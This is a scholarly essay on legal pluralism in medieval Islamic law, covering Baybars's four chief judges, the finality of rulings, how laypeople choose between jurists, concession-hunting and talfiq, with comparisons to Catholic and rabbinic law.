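Shafi'i judges had stricter rules of evidence, and Rapoport finds them granting such releases only in the fifteenth century, in one case after a year's absence. They could still award a wife money without ending her marriage. In 1395 the wife of Musa al-Qudsi told the Shafi'i judge in Jerusalem that her husband had been in Yemen for thirteen years and had sent nothing for her or their two children. The judge awarded her 13,000 silver dirhams, about 500 gold dinars, and let her have his property sold to pay it. For the Hanafis, Rapoport cites a single judicial divorce, granted after a fifteen-year absence.

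A poor man's wife could thus be free within a year, if she knew which judge to ask. But if the husband had left a shop or a field, his wife could live on it and so could not seek release for lack of support. She had to rely on the rules for missing men, which usually meant waiting at least four years.

Most couples did not reach that stage. Husbands who were about to travel often left a conditional bill of divorce, which the wife could confirm in court if he stayed away longer than agreed. Others never went to a judge. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Taymiyya dealt with a woman who had nearly starved to death during a year without support and had then remarried. She lost her second marriage because she had not ended her first.

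### Why did Baybars appoint four?

Historians disagree about why Cairo came to have chief judges from several schools. Sherman Jackson, whose argument Daniel (2017) summarises in *Scholarship in “Plain English”*, traces the change to a quarrel among the city's scholars. The Shafi'i chief judge, Ibn Bint al-A'azz, refused to give effect to rulings he disagreed with by judges of other schools. The other schools, and even some Shafi'is, held that he had to approve such rulings whatever he thought of their doctrine. His opponents demanded that the sultan, Baybars, either replace him or limit his power. Baybars did not want to dismiss a respected ally, so he first told him to appoint a deputy from each of the other schools. Three years later Baybars promoted the deputies to chief judges, whose rulings Ibn Bint al-A'azz could not refuse.

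Rapoport thinks the reform was meant to combine predictable rules within each court with a choice between courts. When he first argued this, in *Legal Diversity in the Age of Taqlid* (2003), he complained that historians had offered only political and ideological explanations and had paid little attention to what the reform meant for the courts. His evidence is good on how the system worked but weaker on why Baybars set it up. The clearest example of a sultan matching a judge to local needs is a decree issued 67 years after the reform. Al-Fazari's reply is early enough, but it concerns holding a judge to one school, which a sultan could do without appointing three more judges.

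Jackson's account explains the timing and why the new judges started as deputies. It explains less well why later sultans wanted chief judges of other schools in Gaza or Safed, long after the quarrel in Cairo was over. From the evidence, it seems most likely that a local dispute started the system and its usefulness kept it going, which would make the two accounts compatible.

Quadri (2021), in *Intellectual and Practical Caution as Grounds for Legal Pluralism*, lists several other explanations without choosing among them:

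- The Mongol invasions had driven refugees into Mamluk territory and changed the balance between the schools. This is plausible, but the decree of 1332 justified a Hanbali judge by the contracts people wanted to make, which is a different matter from how many Hanbalis there were.
- The ruling elite, who were mostly Hanafis, wanted a chief judge of their own school. That accounts for one of the three new judges.
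- The sultan wanted to contain the Shafi'i establishment. Jackson replies that neither Baybars nor his predecessors acted as if they feared it. The Shafi'i chief judge also kept the highest rank, along with the wills and the orphans' property.
- The Mamluks wanted to appear as guardians of Sunni orthodoxy. Baybars certainly needed legitimacy, and in 1262 he had built a Hall of Justice below the Cairo Citadel, where he heard petitions twice a week. But almost any legal reform would have served this aim, so it cannot explain why he chose this one.

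Baybars's idea had precedents. The Salihiyya college already had a professor of law for each of the four schools, and there is evidence that the Fatimids, the Shi'i dynasty that ruled Egypt until 1171, had once appointed four judges from Sunni and Shi'i schools at the same time. Quadri adds that Shafi'i jurists had long advised people to act, where they could, in a way that other schools would also accept. He suggests that this advice made respect for other schools a matter of piety as well as policy, but not that it influenced Baybars.

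### Why one judge had to honour another's decision

Four courts in one city need the rule that Ibn Bint al-A'azz would not follow, that a judge must uphold the rulings of judges from other schools. Suppose a Hanbali judge releases a wife from her marriage and she remarries, and then her first husband comes home and sues before a Hanafi judge. Under Hanafi doctrine, she should still be his wife. If the Hanafi judge may decide the case afresh, the first husband can win her back, and her second husband can then go to a Hanbali judge. Nobody could safely rely on a judgment when marrying, buying or lending.

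Long before 1265, Muslim jurists had limited when a judge could reverse another judge's ruling. Powers (1992), in *On Judicial Review in Islamic Law*, cites reports that the early caliphs let their predecessors' judgments stand even when they disagreed with them. When the people of Najran asked the fourth caliph, Ali, to reverse a decision by Umar, he refused. In the ninth century the Hanafi jurist al-Khassaf wrote that a judgment is binding and that a later judge may reverse it on only two grounds. The first is that the original judge was unfit to judge, for example because he had been guilty of slander. The second is that the judgment contradicts a Quranic text whose plain meaning everyone accepts, a very widely transmitted report of the Prophet's practice, or the consensus of jurists.

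Al-Khassaf's second ground matters most in a system of several schools. If the Hanbalis hold a rule and the Hanafis reject it, their disagreement means there is no consensus against the rule, so a judgment based on it is normally safe.

However, early jurists did not always extend this protection to one another. Powers reports that al-Shaybani, a founder of Hanafi doctrine, allowed the reversal of a judgment that rested on a single witness and an oath, a form of proof that other schools accept in property cases. Al-Shaybani evidently thought the point too clear to count as a real disagreement, and Ibn Bint al-A'azz could have said the same about many rulings he blocked.

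Al-Qarafi, a Maliki who lived in Cairo at the time of the reform, gives the fullest theory in *The Criterion for Distinguishing Legal Opinions from Judicial Rulings*. He compares a mufti to a translator, who reports what he understands God's law to be, and a judge to a deputy with power to act. In his view, when qualified jurists disagree, God has authorised the judge to settle the particular case, and the judge's decision creates an obligation that did not exist before. Even a mufti who rejects the doctrine behind a judgment must therefore treat the judgment as the law for those parties.

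In one of his examples, a man tells a woman, "If I marry you, you are divorced," and then marries her. Malikis hold that the divorce takes effect at once. Shafi'is hold that the words have no effect, because she was not his wife when he said them. If a Shafi'i judge upholds the marriage, a Maliki mufti may no longer tell this couple that they are divorced, though he may still tell other couples in the same situation that they are.

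Al-Qarafi also limits this power to disputes over worldly interests, such as property and marriage, and excludes worship. If a Shafi'i judge accepts one witness to the new moon and announces that the fast of Ramadan has begun, a Maliki, whose school requires two, does not have to fast, because the announcement is only an opinion, even though it comes from a judge. A judgment that contradicts consensus or a clear text has no force either. Al-Qarafi puts administrative acts, such as fixing the amount of a wife's allowance, in a separate class. These are binding, but a later official may revise them.

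His theory lets a judge of one school honour the ruling of another without agreeing with it. A Hanafi judge who leaves the Hanbali release in place is accepting that someone with authority has decided this woman's case, not accepting Hanbali doctrine. This works on both the one-truth and the many-truths view, because neither makes a judge's authority depend on finding the right answer.

### Where finality failed

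Ibn Khaldun found that many muftis in Cairo ignored such limits. By his account, each party to a suit hired one, the two muftis gave contradictory opinions to please their clients, and some muftis issued opinions against judgments already delivered. He blamed the four schools for making this easier, since a mufti could usually find a doctrine that conflicted with the one the judge had used. Ibn Khaldun had made enemies of these men and was defending his own record, so he may well have exaggerated.

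Finality had a drawback even when everyone respected it. If four judges can each give a binding judgment, a powerful man needs only one of them on his side. In 1330 the amir Qawsun wanted the site of a public bathhouse in Cairo for his mosque, but the bathhouse was an endowment. Someone broke down its side wall, and witnesses then testified that the building was a dangerous ruin. One official witness refused to sign, saying that he had bathed there that morning. The Hanbali chief judge allowed the sale, because his school permits the sale of ruined endowments.

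Some such cases could have happened with a single school of judges. In 1317 the sultan wanted to exchange some endowed land, and the Hanafi chief judge refused, saying Hanafi law forbade it. Another Hanafi judge promised a favourable ruling in return for the office, was appointed, and ruled as promised. Having several chief judges could even help them resist pressure. When the amir Sarghitmish tried in 1353 to cancel a fallen vizier's endowments, the Shafi'i chief judge opposed him, the Hanbali supported the Shafi'i, and Sarghitmish gave up. Morimoto describes such successes as rare in the chronicles, but chroniclers had more reason to write about scandals than about judges who did their job.

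The sultan, who appointed the judges, could also bypass all four schools. The judges had to treat one another's rulings as final, but he did not. In 1352–53 some Persian merchants complained to him that traders in Cairo had taken their goods and not paid. The traders had proved to the Hanafi chief judge that they were unable to pay, and he had jailed them and declared some of them bankrupt. This was the strictest treatment any of the four schools offered, since the others would not have jailed them. But a debtor with hidden money could wait in prison until the foreigners left. The sultan took the traders out of the judge's prison and gave them to his chamberlain, a military officer, who punished them until they paid. The sultan also banned the judge from hearing cases between merchants and debtors. Rapoport treats this as a sign that the four schools no longer gave the ruler enough flexibility.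 By 1387 Sultan Barquq was personally hearing appeals from both judges and chamberlains.

### One pope over many churches

The Catholic Church also has one government and several sets of rules, but it attaches the law to the person instead of the court. The pope heads the Latin Church, to which most Catholics belong, and 23 Eastern churches, such as the Maronite and the Ukrainian Greek Catholic. They share one doctrine but differ in liturgy and in many rules. For example, most Eastern churches ordain married men as priests, which the Latin Church does only in exceptional cases. Latin Catholics live under a 1983 code, and Eastern Catholics live under a 1990 code and the particular law of their own church.

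A child normally joins its parents' church at baptism. Under canon 112 of the 1983 code, a Latin Catholic can later transfer to an Eastern church with permission from the Holy See. A husband or wife may transfer to the other's church without that permission, when they marry or at any time during the marriage, and may return when the marriage ends. Children under fourteen move with a parent who transfers, and may go back once they turn fourteen. Under the same canon, receiving the sacraments in another church, however long this continues, does not make someone a member of it, so a Latin Catholic who goes to a Ukrainian parish every Sunday for thirty years remains under Latin law.

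A resident of Cairo could take his lease to a Hanbali judge and a claim against his debtor to a Hanafi judge in the same week, but a Catholic who transfers to another Catholic church must accept all of its discipline, including the parts he likes less. This requirement prevents most picking and choosing among the churches' rules without anyone examining motives. It is hard on someone with a good reason to borrow a single rule, such as the wife of a missing man.

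Personal law of this kind causes problems when two people with different laws deal with each other. In the Catholic Church, the pope can solve them by legislating. A Latin deacon can validly preside at the wedding of two Latin Catholics, but Eastern law requires a priest. In 2016 Pope Francis changed the Latin code so that only a priest can preside if either party is Eastern. The Sunni schools had no common legislator to write such a rule, so a case between followers of different schools had to go to a judge of one school or another.

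### Two courts in one city

The rabbis of the Talmud asked whether a community should have rival courts. Deuteronomy 14:1 forbids people to gash themselves in mourning, and the rabbis also read the Hebrew verb as a ban on splitting into factions. In Yevamot 13b–14a, Abaye, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, says the ban applies to two courts in one city when one rules like the House of Shammai and the other like the House of Hillel, but not to courts in different cities. His contemporary Rava objects that the two Houses were themselves like two courts in one city. He limits the ban to a single court in which half the members rule one way and half the other.

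Abaye would have objected to Cairo's four chief judges, because he worried about neighbours living under opposite rulings. Rava would have accepted them, because he cared more that each court should give one answer. Maimonides later followed Abaye in his code, because he thought that two courts with different customs in one city would cause great strife. Asher ben Jehiel, around 1300, followed Rava. Sixteenth-century Salonica had Jewish congregations from many places, and Samuel de Medina treated each one as a city of its own, which kept Abaye's rule in force but removed most of its effect.

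The Houses of Hillel and Shammai disagreed about which widows could marry a dead husband's brother. The House of Shammai allowed some marriages whose children the House of Hillel considered illegitimate and unfit to marry most other Jews. Yet the Mishnah reports that the two groups went on marrying into each other's families. According to the Talmud, the House of Shammai told the House of Hillel which families were affected, and the House of Hillel avoided those matches. This arrangement depended on people volunteering information that could prevent their own children's marriages. But neither House had to accept the other's ruling as binding, whereas a Hanafi judge had to accept a Hanbali judgment.

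## Who may choose among rulings, and on what grounds?

Suppose the wife of a missing man asks two jurists whether she may remarry. A Hanafi tells her to wait until her husband would be 90, and a Maliki tells her to wait four years after a judge's search. Both jurists are competent, and she doesn't know enough law to judge whose argument is better. Muslim jurists disagreed about what she should do next, and rabbis developed their own rules for people who receive conflicting rulings.

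### Finding a qualified jurist

Al-Ghazali thought a layperson was right to ask a scholar about the law. If everyone had to work out the law alone, he argued, nobody would farm or trade, and the scholars would perish with the rest. But the layperson has to choose whom to ask with some care. Al-Ghazali lets a newcomer to a town presume that a scholar is honest, because most scholars are, but not that a stranger is a scholar, because most people are not. He prefers wide repute as proof of learning, though he thinks one or two upright witnesses may be enough. *Islamic Legal Thought* (Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky, 2013) includes Ebrahim Moosa's translation of the passage.

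The Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi (died 1277) gives more of the work to scholars and the ruler. In *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* (2019), a translation of his chapter on the subject, he reports that Malik gave no opinions until seventy people had testified that he was fit to, and that Malik once answered 32 of 48 questions with "I don't know." He also cites an earlier writer who wanted the ruler to ask reliable scholars who was qualified and to forbid everyone else to give opinions. If a town has only a man who has memorised a law book, people should try to reach a jurist elsewhere. If they cannot, he may read out the ruling on their exact case, but he may not extend it to a similar one.

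If a town has several qualified jurists, al-Ghazali lets a layperson ask any of them, not only the best. He relies on the practice of Muhammad's companions, who let people take questions to lesser figures even when Abu Bakr and Umar, the first two caliphs, were available. A harder question arises when a layperson asks two jurists and they disagree.

### When the answers conflict

Al-Ghazali says that a woman who gets contradictory answers from two jurists should first go back to both, tell them about the contradiction, and ask what she is bound to do. If they leave it to her, she may choose. She may also choose if neither gives way and she thinks them equally good, since she has to do something. But if she thinks one more learned, she should follow him. Al-Ghazali compares her to the parent of a very sick child. A parent who treats the child without asking a physician is negligent, and so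 is one who asks two and ignores the better one.

The theologian al-Baqillani (died 1013) let a person seeking a ruling choose the less learned of two jurists, because that jurist is still qualified. This fits the many-truths view. Al-Ghazali shared that view, and so accepted that the less learned jurist's ruling could be correct, but he still required people to follow the more learned one. He reasoned that any jurist may overlook a decisive text, and that the more learned one is less likely to. He also argued on moral grounds that the law should restrain people's desires.

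Al-Shatibi (died 1388), a Maliki in Granada, objected to free choice among rulings mainly on moral grounds. In passages translated in Rahman's *Imām al-Shāṭibī’s Views on Divergences in Juristic Opinions*, al-Shatibi writes that God gave the law to free people from the pull of their own desires. He argues that a jurist's answer is to a layperson what a sacred text is to a jurist. A jurist with two conflicting texts must decide which is stronger rather than pick the one he likes, and a layperson must do the same with two jurists who disagree. Otherwise the layperson has no duty on any disputed question, because someone who may follow either the jurist who forbids an act or the jurist who permits it may do as she pleases. Al-Shatibi complained that when a mufti forbade something, people already answered that jurists disagreed about it, as if that made it lawful. Some muftis also gave friends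 and relatives rulings they would not have given anyone else.

Al-Qarafi and his teacher Ibn Abd al-Salam accepted that free choice among rulings would loosen people's obligations, and did not mind. According to Fadel (2023), in *Islamic Jurisprudence, Islamic Law, and Modernity*, they reasoned that God gave the law to benefit people and that hardship for its own sake benefits nobody, so a disagreement among jurists leaves people freer. One of the two limits al-Qarafi set was that a person must not mix rulings so that no jurist would accept the result. A follower of al-Shafi'i asked him about praying in clothes stitched with pig's hair, which Malik considered pure. Al-Qarafi told him that he could follow Malik, but would then also have to meet Malik's rules for washing before prayer, and could not wipe just part of his head, as al-Shafi'i allowed. Otherwise both Malik and al-Shafi'i would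 call the prayer void. He added that the man might be better off staying with his own school.

Al-Qarafi also ruled out any opinion so weak that another judge would overturn a judgment based on it. His example is the Hanafi rule that gives a neighbour the first right to buy adjoining land. This rule was standard doctrine in a school he accepted as orthodox. The free choice he allows is therefore narrower than it looks, because a jurist can always restrict it by declaring a rival school's rule untenable.

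Al-Amidi (died 1233) also allowed free choice, though he believed only one answer was right. He admitted that the argument for weighing the jurists against one another was stronger, but accepted free choice because Muhammad's companions had let people ask whom they liked. Al-Shatibi thought this misread the precedent, because people who asked the nearest companion had not heard a contrary answer. They were following someone's honest reading of the sources, whereas a person who picks between two answers she already knows is following her own preference.

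Other jurists wanted laypeople to settle the matter in advance. Al-Kiya al-Harrasi (died 1110), who shared a teacher with al-Ghazali, required them to choose one school and keep to it. Rahman finds the same conclusion in al-Shatibi, who lets people change schools only by moving over completely, as a Latin Catholic does on joining an Eastern church. Al-Nawawi saw no proof that anyone had to join a school, and many muftis now agree. IslamWeb's *Guidelines on Following the Four Madhhabs and Moving Between Them* (2026), for example, answers a question about bathing by Hanbali rules, washing by Shafi'i rules and praying by Hanafi ones. IslamWeb's muftis let people follow different schools on different questions and tell them to prefer the most learned and God-fearing scholar. If two scholars seem equal, the muftis note, some jurists favour the stricter answer and some the more lenient. The muftis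 lean towards letting people choose freely between them, provided they are not seeking out concessions.

### How can a layperson tell who is more learned?

Al-Ghazali, al-Shatibi and the IslamWeb muftis all ask laypeople to judge jurists, even though laypeople cannot judge the law. Al-Ghazali anticipated this objection and replied that patients cannot judge medicine either, yet they learn which physician is better from his reputation and from other physicians' deference to him. A layperson can rank jurists by the same outward signs. She should not try to weigh the jurists' arguments herself, a practice that al-Ghazali's teacher, al-Juwayni, dismissed as idiocy.

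This method works best within one school, where jurists study the same books and know which colleagues they consult on hard cases. It works badly between schools. As a young man, al-Ghazali, a Shafi'i, wrote that Abu Hanifa was no master jurist and cited a mistake in Arabic grammar as evidence. A layperson who asked him at that time to rank the founders would have got a partisan answer. Arabi and colleagues record that a modern editor has defended the grammar and that al-Ghazali later wrote of Abu Hanifa with respect.

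Al-Juwayni thought that no number of witnesses could establish by hearsay that a man was a qualified jurist, so the layperson should simply ask the man whether he was one. Fadel sees some sense in this seemingly naive advice, because honesty matters as much as learning and shows only over time. A layperson has to begin by trusting someone, and can then watch how he behaves. Al-Shatibi suggested watching whether a jurist does in private what he tells others to do.

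Fadel also asks why laypeople may judge jurists but not rulings. Muslim theologians credited ordinary people with enough reason to grasp the truths of their religion, so it is odd to call them unable to judge between two legal opinions. He answers that self-interest distorts their judgment of rulings. A wife who wants to remarry is a poor judge of whether the law lets her, but she can judge fairly whether a jurist is honest. Fadel concedes that nobody has developed this into a full theory.

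His answer has two problems. First, character is easier to observe than learning, and an honest jurist can still be wrong. Second, once the wife knows which jurist would release her, she has a reason to find him more trustworthy. Her ranking is most reliable if she makes it before she has a case, which is the best argument for committing to a school in advance. But most people followed the school of their region without ranking anyone.

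Al-Ghazali lets someone who honestly cannot tell which of two good jurists is better choose between them. Al-Juwayni and al-Shatibi went further and held that such a person has no obligation to God on that question. Al-Juwayni compared this person to someone on a desert island who knows only the foundations of Islam. The strictest theorists therefore allow an exemption that could cover a great many people.

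### "Consult your heart"

A well-known report about Muhammad seems to let laypeople bypass the jurists. When a man named Wabisa asked him about right and wrong, Muhammad told him three times to ask his heart, because right conduct leaves the heart at ease and sin unsettles it, whatever opinions people give. Al-Khatib's *Consult Your Heart* pairs this with another saying that defines sin as what rankles in your chest and what you would hate other people to see.

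Yaqeen Institute's *Follow Your Heart or Trust the Scholars* (2026), an essay by the historian Ovamir Anjum, points out that a longer version of the report about Wabisa ends with a ban on eating donkeys and beasts with canine teeth. Muhammad gave Wabisa these fixed rules on the same occasion, so he cannot have meant that feelings override them. Anjum also warns that people can mistake the opinions of those around them for conscience.

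The saying is most useful when the questioner knows something the jurist does not. Muhammad warned that he might rule for the more eloquent of two litigants, and that a winner who knew the property belonged to the other man must not take it. A fatwa likewise depends on what the questioner has said. If only the wife knows that her husband has sent her a letter, and she keeps quiet about it, no mufti's permission will make her second marriage lawful.

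Read this way, the heart mostly works as a check on permissions. Muhammad told Wabisa to distrust an act that troubled him even if people approved it, but he did not say that feeling comfortable with an act made it lawful over the jurists' objections. The fourteenth-century Shafi'i jurist Taqi al-Din al-Subki applied a similar test to disputed questions. In Rahman's translation, he says that someone sins if he knows only that scholars disagree about whether an act is lawful and does it without being convinced that it is. This test rules out indifference, but people can still deceive themselves, since they are quite easily convinced of what suits them.

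### Acting so that every school would approve

A person can sometimes avoid choosing between jurists by doing something they all accept. Shafi'i writers recommend this in a maxim, that it is better to avoid disagreement. Quadri traces its use in the rules for travellers, who may shorten the noon, afternoon and night prayers from four cycles of words and movements to two. Shafi'i law allows but does not require this on a journey of two days or more. Hanafi law requires it on a journey of three days or more and forbids it on a shorter one.

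| Length of journey | Shafi'i law | Hanafi law | What satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under two days | Full prayer | Full prayer | Full prayer |
| Two days, but under three | Full or shortened | Full prayer | Full prayer |
| Three days or more | Full or shortened | Shortened prayer | Shortened prayer |

A cautious Shafi'i on a two-day journey therefore prays in full, giving up a concession that his own school allows so that his prayer is valid whichever school is right. Al-Shafi'i himself is said to have preferred not to shorten his prayers on journeys of less than three days. Caution can also mean doing less. On a three-day journey, the cautious Shafi'i shortens his prayer, because a Hanafi would object to the full one.

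The maxim rests partly on humility. Ibn Abd al-Salam thought people should avoid disagreement because the other side might be right. Another Shafi'i, Taj al-Din al-Subki, praised a man who believes chess is lawful but still does not play, in case those who forbid it are right. Both considered such caution better but not obligatory, so Ibn Abd al-Salam could recommend it and still let people follow any sound opinion.

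The maxim does not help when no action would satisfy every school. For example, some jurists require a worshipper to recite the Quran while standing behind a prayer leader, and Hanafis forbid it. Caution can also be too great a burden. It adds only a few minutes of prayer for a traveller, but for the missing man's wife it means waiting, perhaps for sixty years, because all the schools would allow her to wait. Some people cannot take the cautious course at all. As Yaqeen Institute points out, a judge cannot decline to rule because the evidence is incomplete, and a parent cannot stop feeding a family because an income is not perfectly pure.

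### Asking a second sage

The rabbis limited how a person could choose between sages' rulings. According to a teaching in the Babylonian Talmud (Avodah Zarah 7a), someone who has asked a sage and been told that something is forbidden should not ask another sage who might permit it. If two sages are present and disagree, the questioner follows the one who is greater in wisdom and in number, which commentators have taken to mean the number of his students or supporters. If neither is greater, the questioner follows the stricter, according to an anonymous opinion. Rabbi Joshua ben Korha holds that the questioner follows the stricter sage on biblical law and the more lenient one on law that the rabbis added. The Babylonian rabbi Joseph decided in favour of Joshua ben Korha.

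Cooking beef in milk breaks a biblical law, for example, while the ban on chicken with milk is rabbinic. If some milk falls into a pot of beef and two equally good rabbis disagree about whether the food is permitted, the cook throws it away, but if the pot holds chicken, she may serve it. This rule is more precise than telling people always to be strict or always lenient, because it makes the amount of caution depend on how serious a mistake would be. It also leaves the cook no choice about whom to follow once she knows which kind of law is involved.

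The ban on asking again has exceptions. In another passage (Niddah 20b), a woman named Yalta shows a sage some blood to learn whether it has made her ritually impure, and he says it has. She takes it to a second sage, who at first says the same. Then she explains that the first sage always declares blood like this pure, but his eye hurts today. The second sage accepts this and declares it pure. Yalta asked again because she had reason to think the first ruling was a mistake, not because she wanted a kinder judge, and she told the second sage her reason.

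The Tosafists made a similar distinction. They held that the ban applies to the second sage, who may not simply permit what a colleague has forbidden, and that the questioner may ask again if she mentions the first answer. Moses Isserles adopted this in his notes to Karo's code. He let the second rabbi overrule a plain error, or persuade the first rabbi to change his mind. Requiring disclosure achieves much of what al-Shatibi wanted a pure motive to achieve, and disclosure is far easier to check. A questioner can still hide the first answer, but she will know that she is breaking the rule.

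### Relying on a minority in time of need

Rabbinic law generally follows the majority, but the Mishnah also records losing opinions. Eduyot 1:5 explains that a later court may agree with the minority view and rely on it. A later court can normally overturn an earlier one only if it is greater in wisdom and in number, and a recorded dissent gives it support for doing so. In the next passage of Eduyot, Rabbi Judah gives nearly the opposite reason. If someone claims to have a tradition that contradicts the law, others can tell him that he has merely heard the losing opinion.

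In the Tosefta, a companion to the Mishnah, Rabbi Judah says that the rabbis kept minority opinions because people might someday need them. In an example from the Talmud (Berakhot 9a), two scholars got drunk at the wedding of Rabbi Joshua ben Levi's son and had still not recited the evening prayer when dawn broke. Rabbi Simeon thought that one could recite it that late, and Joshua ben Levi told them that they could rely on Simeon's opinion in a time of pressing need. Their own drinking had caused the need, but they had already missed the usual time, so the strict opinion would have left them with no way to do their duty.

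Later authorities worried about how far this could go. Isserles wrote that a judge should not say he will rule as he likes wherever authorities disagree. Even in pressing need, Isserles let people follow a lesser authority against a greater one only if they also faced a serious financial loss. This condition keeps people from avoiding any rule they dislike just by claiming need. A rabbi still has to decide how much hardship is enough.

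Hanafi muftis used the same ground when they let a missing man's wife follow the Maliki rule. The rabbis, who usually required two witnesses, helped such wives by accepting a single witness to a husband's death. They explained that they were being lenient so that the wife would not remain chained to him.

### The defendant who sides with the minority

In a lawsuit over money, a Jewish defendant can rely on a minority opinion even without hardship. The plea is called *kim li*, roughly "I am convinced" in Aramaic. It rests on the rule that a person claiming money from someone else has to prove the claim. If the authorities disagree about the law, the claimant has not proved it.

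Suppose a buyer demands 100 coins from a seller over a contract. Most authorities would make the seller pay, but a few respected ones would not. The seller can say he follows the minority view, and the court will let him keep the money. He does not have to show that the view is right, or even that he had heard of it before the dispute. The plea protects whoever holds the money, so the buyer could use it to keep the 100 coins if she already had them.

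Al-Shatibi would have disliked this plea, since the seller picks an opinion because it favours him. A year later the seller might be the claimant in a similar case and call the same opinion wrong. The rabbis could allow the plea because a court that leaves the money where it is only refuses to use force while the law is in doubt, without declaring the minority view correct. But the plea favours whoever has possession, so borrowers do better than lenders, and any dispute among scholars makes debts harder to collect.

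Rabbis therefore limited the plea. They disagreed about whether one dissenting authority was enough to support it against many. In the eighteenth century, Jonathan Eybeschutz did not allow the plea against rulings that Karo's code and Isserles's notes had settled.

### Grounds that can conflict

The rules in both traditions are based on five grounds for following one ruling over another: expertise, prior commitment, caution, need and the burden of proof. These grounds do not all lead to the same ruling for the missing man's wife.

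- By expertise, she follows whichever jurist she honestly thinks more learned and trustworthy, and this could be the Hanafi or the Maliki.
- If she is committed to the Hanafi school, she waits.
- Caution also tells her to wait, because every school accepts a wife who waits and not every school accepts one who remarries.
- If she is destitute or fears falling into adultery, need lets her use the Maliki rule, as later Hanafis agreed.
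- The burden of proof is against her, since the marriage is certain and the death is not.

The grounds also differ in how easily someone else can check them. A judge can see who holds the money, and neighbours know which school a family follows. Few people will pretend to be cautious when caution puts them at a disadvantage. Nobody can see whether a woman really thinks the Maliki jurist more learned, and others can see only part of her hardship and must rely on her account of what she can bear. Need is the only ground that consistently favours her release, and the one she has most reason to exaggerate.

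## When does choosing among rulings become an abuse?

A destitute Hanafi wife who borrows the Maliki rule on missing husbands does so once, for a reason that later Hanafis accepted. Jurists worried more about concession-hunting and combining, which they treated as separate offences. Concession-hunting makes a habit of such borrowing, while combining can produce an act that no school accepts as a whole.

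Jamaludin and Buang (2017) point out in *Analisis Pandangan Golongan yang Menyokong dan Menentang Penggunaan Talfīq dalam Perundangan Islam* that a person can commit either offence, hunting for concessions or combining rules from different schools, without the other. A concession-hunter can stay within his own school, because its books also contain odd and lenient opinions. Someone who combines rules may take each one from the school with the better evidence, rather than to make his life easier, and end up with stricter duties than his own school imposes.

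### Collecting the easiest rulings

Later jurists told a story about a book that gathered the concessions of all the schools. Scholars who saw it at the caliph's court told him that it was the work of heretics and that no Muslim had ever agreed to put all these easy opinions together. Jamaludin, Pauzi and colleagues (2023), in *Pemikiran Ulama Muta’akhkhirin Berhubung Pengamalan Konsep Talfiq dalam Penyelesaian Hukum Syarak*, find the story in two Hanbali works of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The scholars objected to the collection, even though every opinion in it came from some jurist and a reader might lawfully have followed many of them one at a time.

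A thorough concession-hunter drops any duty that even one jurist drops, and so keeps only the duties that every jurist affirms. A cautious person who tries to satisfy all the schools keeps any duty that even one of them affirms.

Al-Shatibi, who opposed free choice among rulings, thought that the hunter was playing with religion. The Quran tells believers who disagree to refer the matter to God and his messenger, which he took to rule out choosing by desire. He also quoted al-Maziri (died 1141), who had refused a request for an opinion from outside the Maliki school. Al-Maziri said that scruples had almost disappeared and that many people claimed learning they did not have, so if he made an exception, respect for the school would wear away. Al-Shatibi used this to argue against leaving the school even in need. The worry is reasonable when it concerns what muftis should announce in public,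 but a ban that applied even in need would have left the Hanafi wives of India with no remedy.

Ibn Abd al-Barr (died 1071), an Andalusian Maliki, reported a consensus that laypeople may not hunt for concessions. Later jurists doubted that this consensus existed, because Ahmad ibn Hanbal's followers had handed down two answers from him on whether doing so made a person a sinner. The Egyptian Hanafi Ibn al-Humam (died 1457) wrote that he knew of nothing in revelation or reason that stopped a layperson from taking the lighter ruling. The Egyptian Hasan al-Attar (died 1835) tended to agree, as long as the person did not combine rulings.

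Jurists who defended choosing the easier ruling argued that the law aims at ease. God says in the Quran that he wants ease for believers and not hardship. Muhammad said that he had been sent with a tolerant religion, and according to one report he took the easier course whenever he could choose between two. Al-Shatibi answered that the law offers only the kinds of ease that its own principles recognise. Every duty is a burden, and that is what *taklif*, the Arabic term for legal obligation, means. If hardship were enough to cancel a duty, prayer, alms and the pilgrimage would no longer be required. Defenders replied that a person who picks the easier of two ways to perform a duty still performs it.

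This reply works well for a single question, but less well for someone who takes the easiest ruling on every question, because on some of them the most lenient jurist says there is no duty at all. The report about Muhammad's choices also applies only when the easier course was not a sin, and when one jurist permits an act that another forbids, they disagree about whether it is a sin.

Most jurists allowed some borrowing from other schools, so they had to say when it became concession-hunting. Al-Nawawi let laypeople ask any mufti they liked as long as they did not chase concessions. He guessed that the jurists who insisted on one school did not trust people to hold back. If he was right, those jurists valued loyalty to a school mainly as a precaution. Al-Zarkashi (died 1392) counted people as concession-hunters if they took another school's easier rule without its conditions, but not if they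 kept all the conditions.

SeekersGuidance's *Clarifying the Issue of Talfiq in Islamic Law* (2019), which sets out a mainstream Shafi'i position, gives readers questions to ask themselves, including whether they asked the first qualified scholar they came across or looked for the most lenient, and whether they have a real need. IslamWeb reports that some scholars allow concessions in hardship as long as they do not become a regular habit, though nobody specifies how many concessions make a habit.

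Beginners have the most freedom to choose among rulings because they have not yet formed convictions about which is right. SeekersGuidance points out that someone who has studied enough to be convinced of his own school's ruling cannot honestly adopt the opposite one. Al-Kurdi, a later Shafi'i, therefore preferred a weak opinion from within one's own school to a ruling from another, because the weak opinion at least rests on the same legal method.

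### Valid parts and a void whole

The Arabic word for combining rulings, *talfiq*, comes from a verb for stitching pieces of cloth together. Jurists started discussing the practice around the thirteenth century, long after they had started discussing concession-hunting. Al-Attar's example concerns ablution, the washing that Muslims perform before prayer. Ablution includes wiping the head with a wet hand. Certain later events cancel it, and the worshipper then has to wash again.

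Shafi'i law accepts wiping a small part of the head, but holds that touching a person of the opposite sex cancels the ablution. Maliki law requires wiping the whole head, but excuses a touch without desire. If a man follows the Shafi'i rule on wiping, then touches a woman's hand without desire and follows the Maliki rule by praying without washing again, his ablution is invalid under both schools.

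| What he does | Shafi'i law | Maliki law |
|---|---|---|
| Wipes a small part of his head | Valid | Not valid |
| Touches a woman without desire | Cancels the ablution | No effect |
| Prays | Prayer void | Prayer void |

He has followed a recognised ruling at each step, yet a Shafi'i would say that the touch broke his ablution, and a Maliki would say that it was never valid. His ablution is also invalid under the other two schools. Hanafi law excuses the touch but requires him to wipe a quarter of his head, and Hanbali law requires him to wipe all of it.

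In cases like this, each part of the act has a school that accepts it, but no school accepts every part. Having different schools accept different parts does not guarantee that the act is valid, though it is easy to assume that it does.

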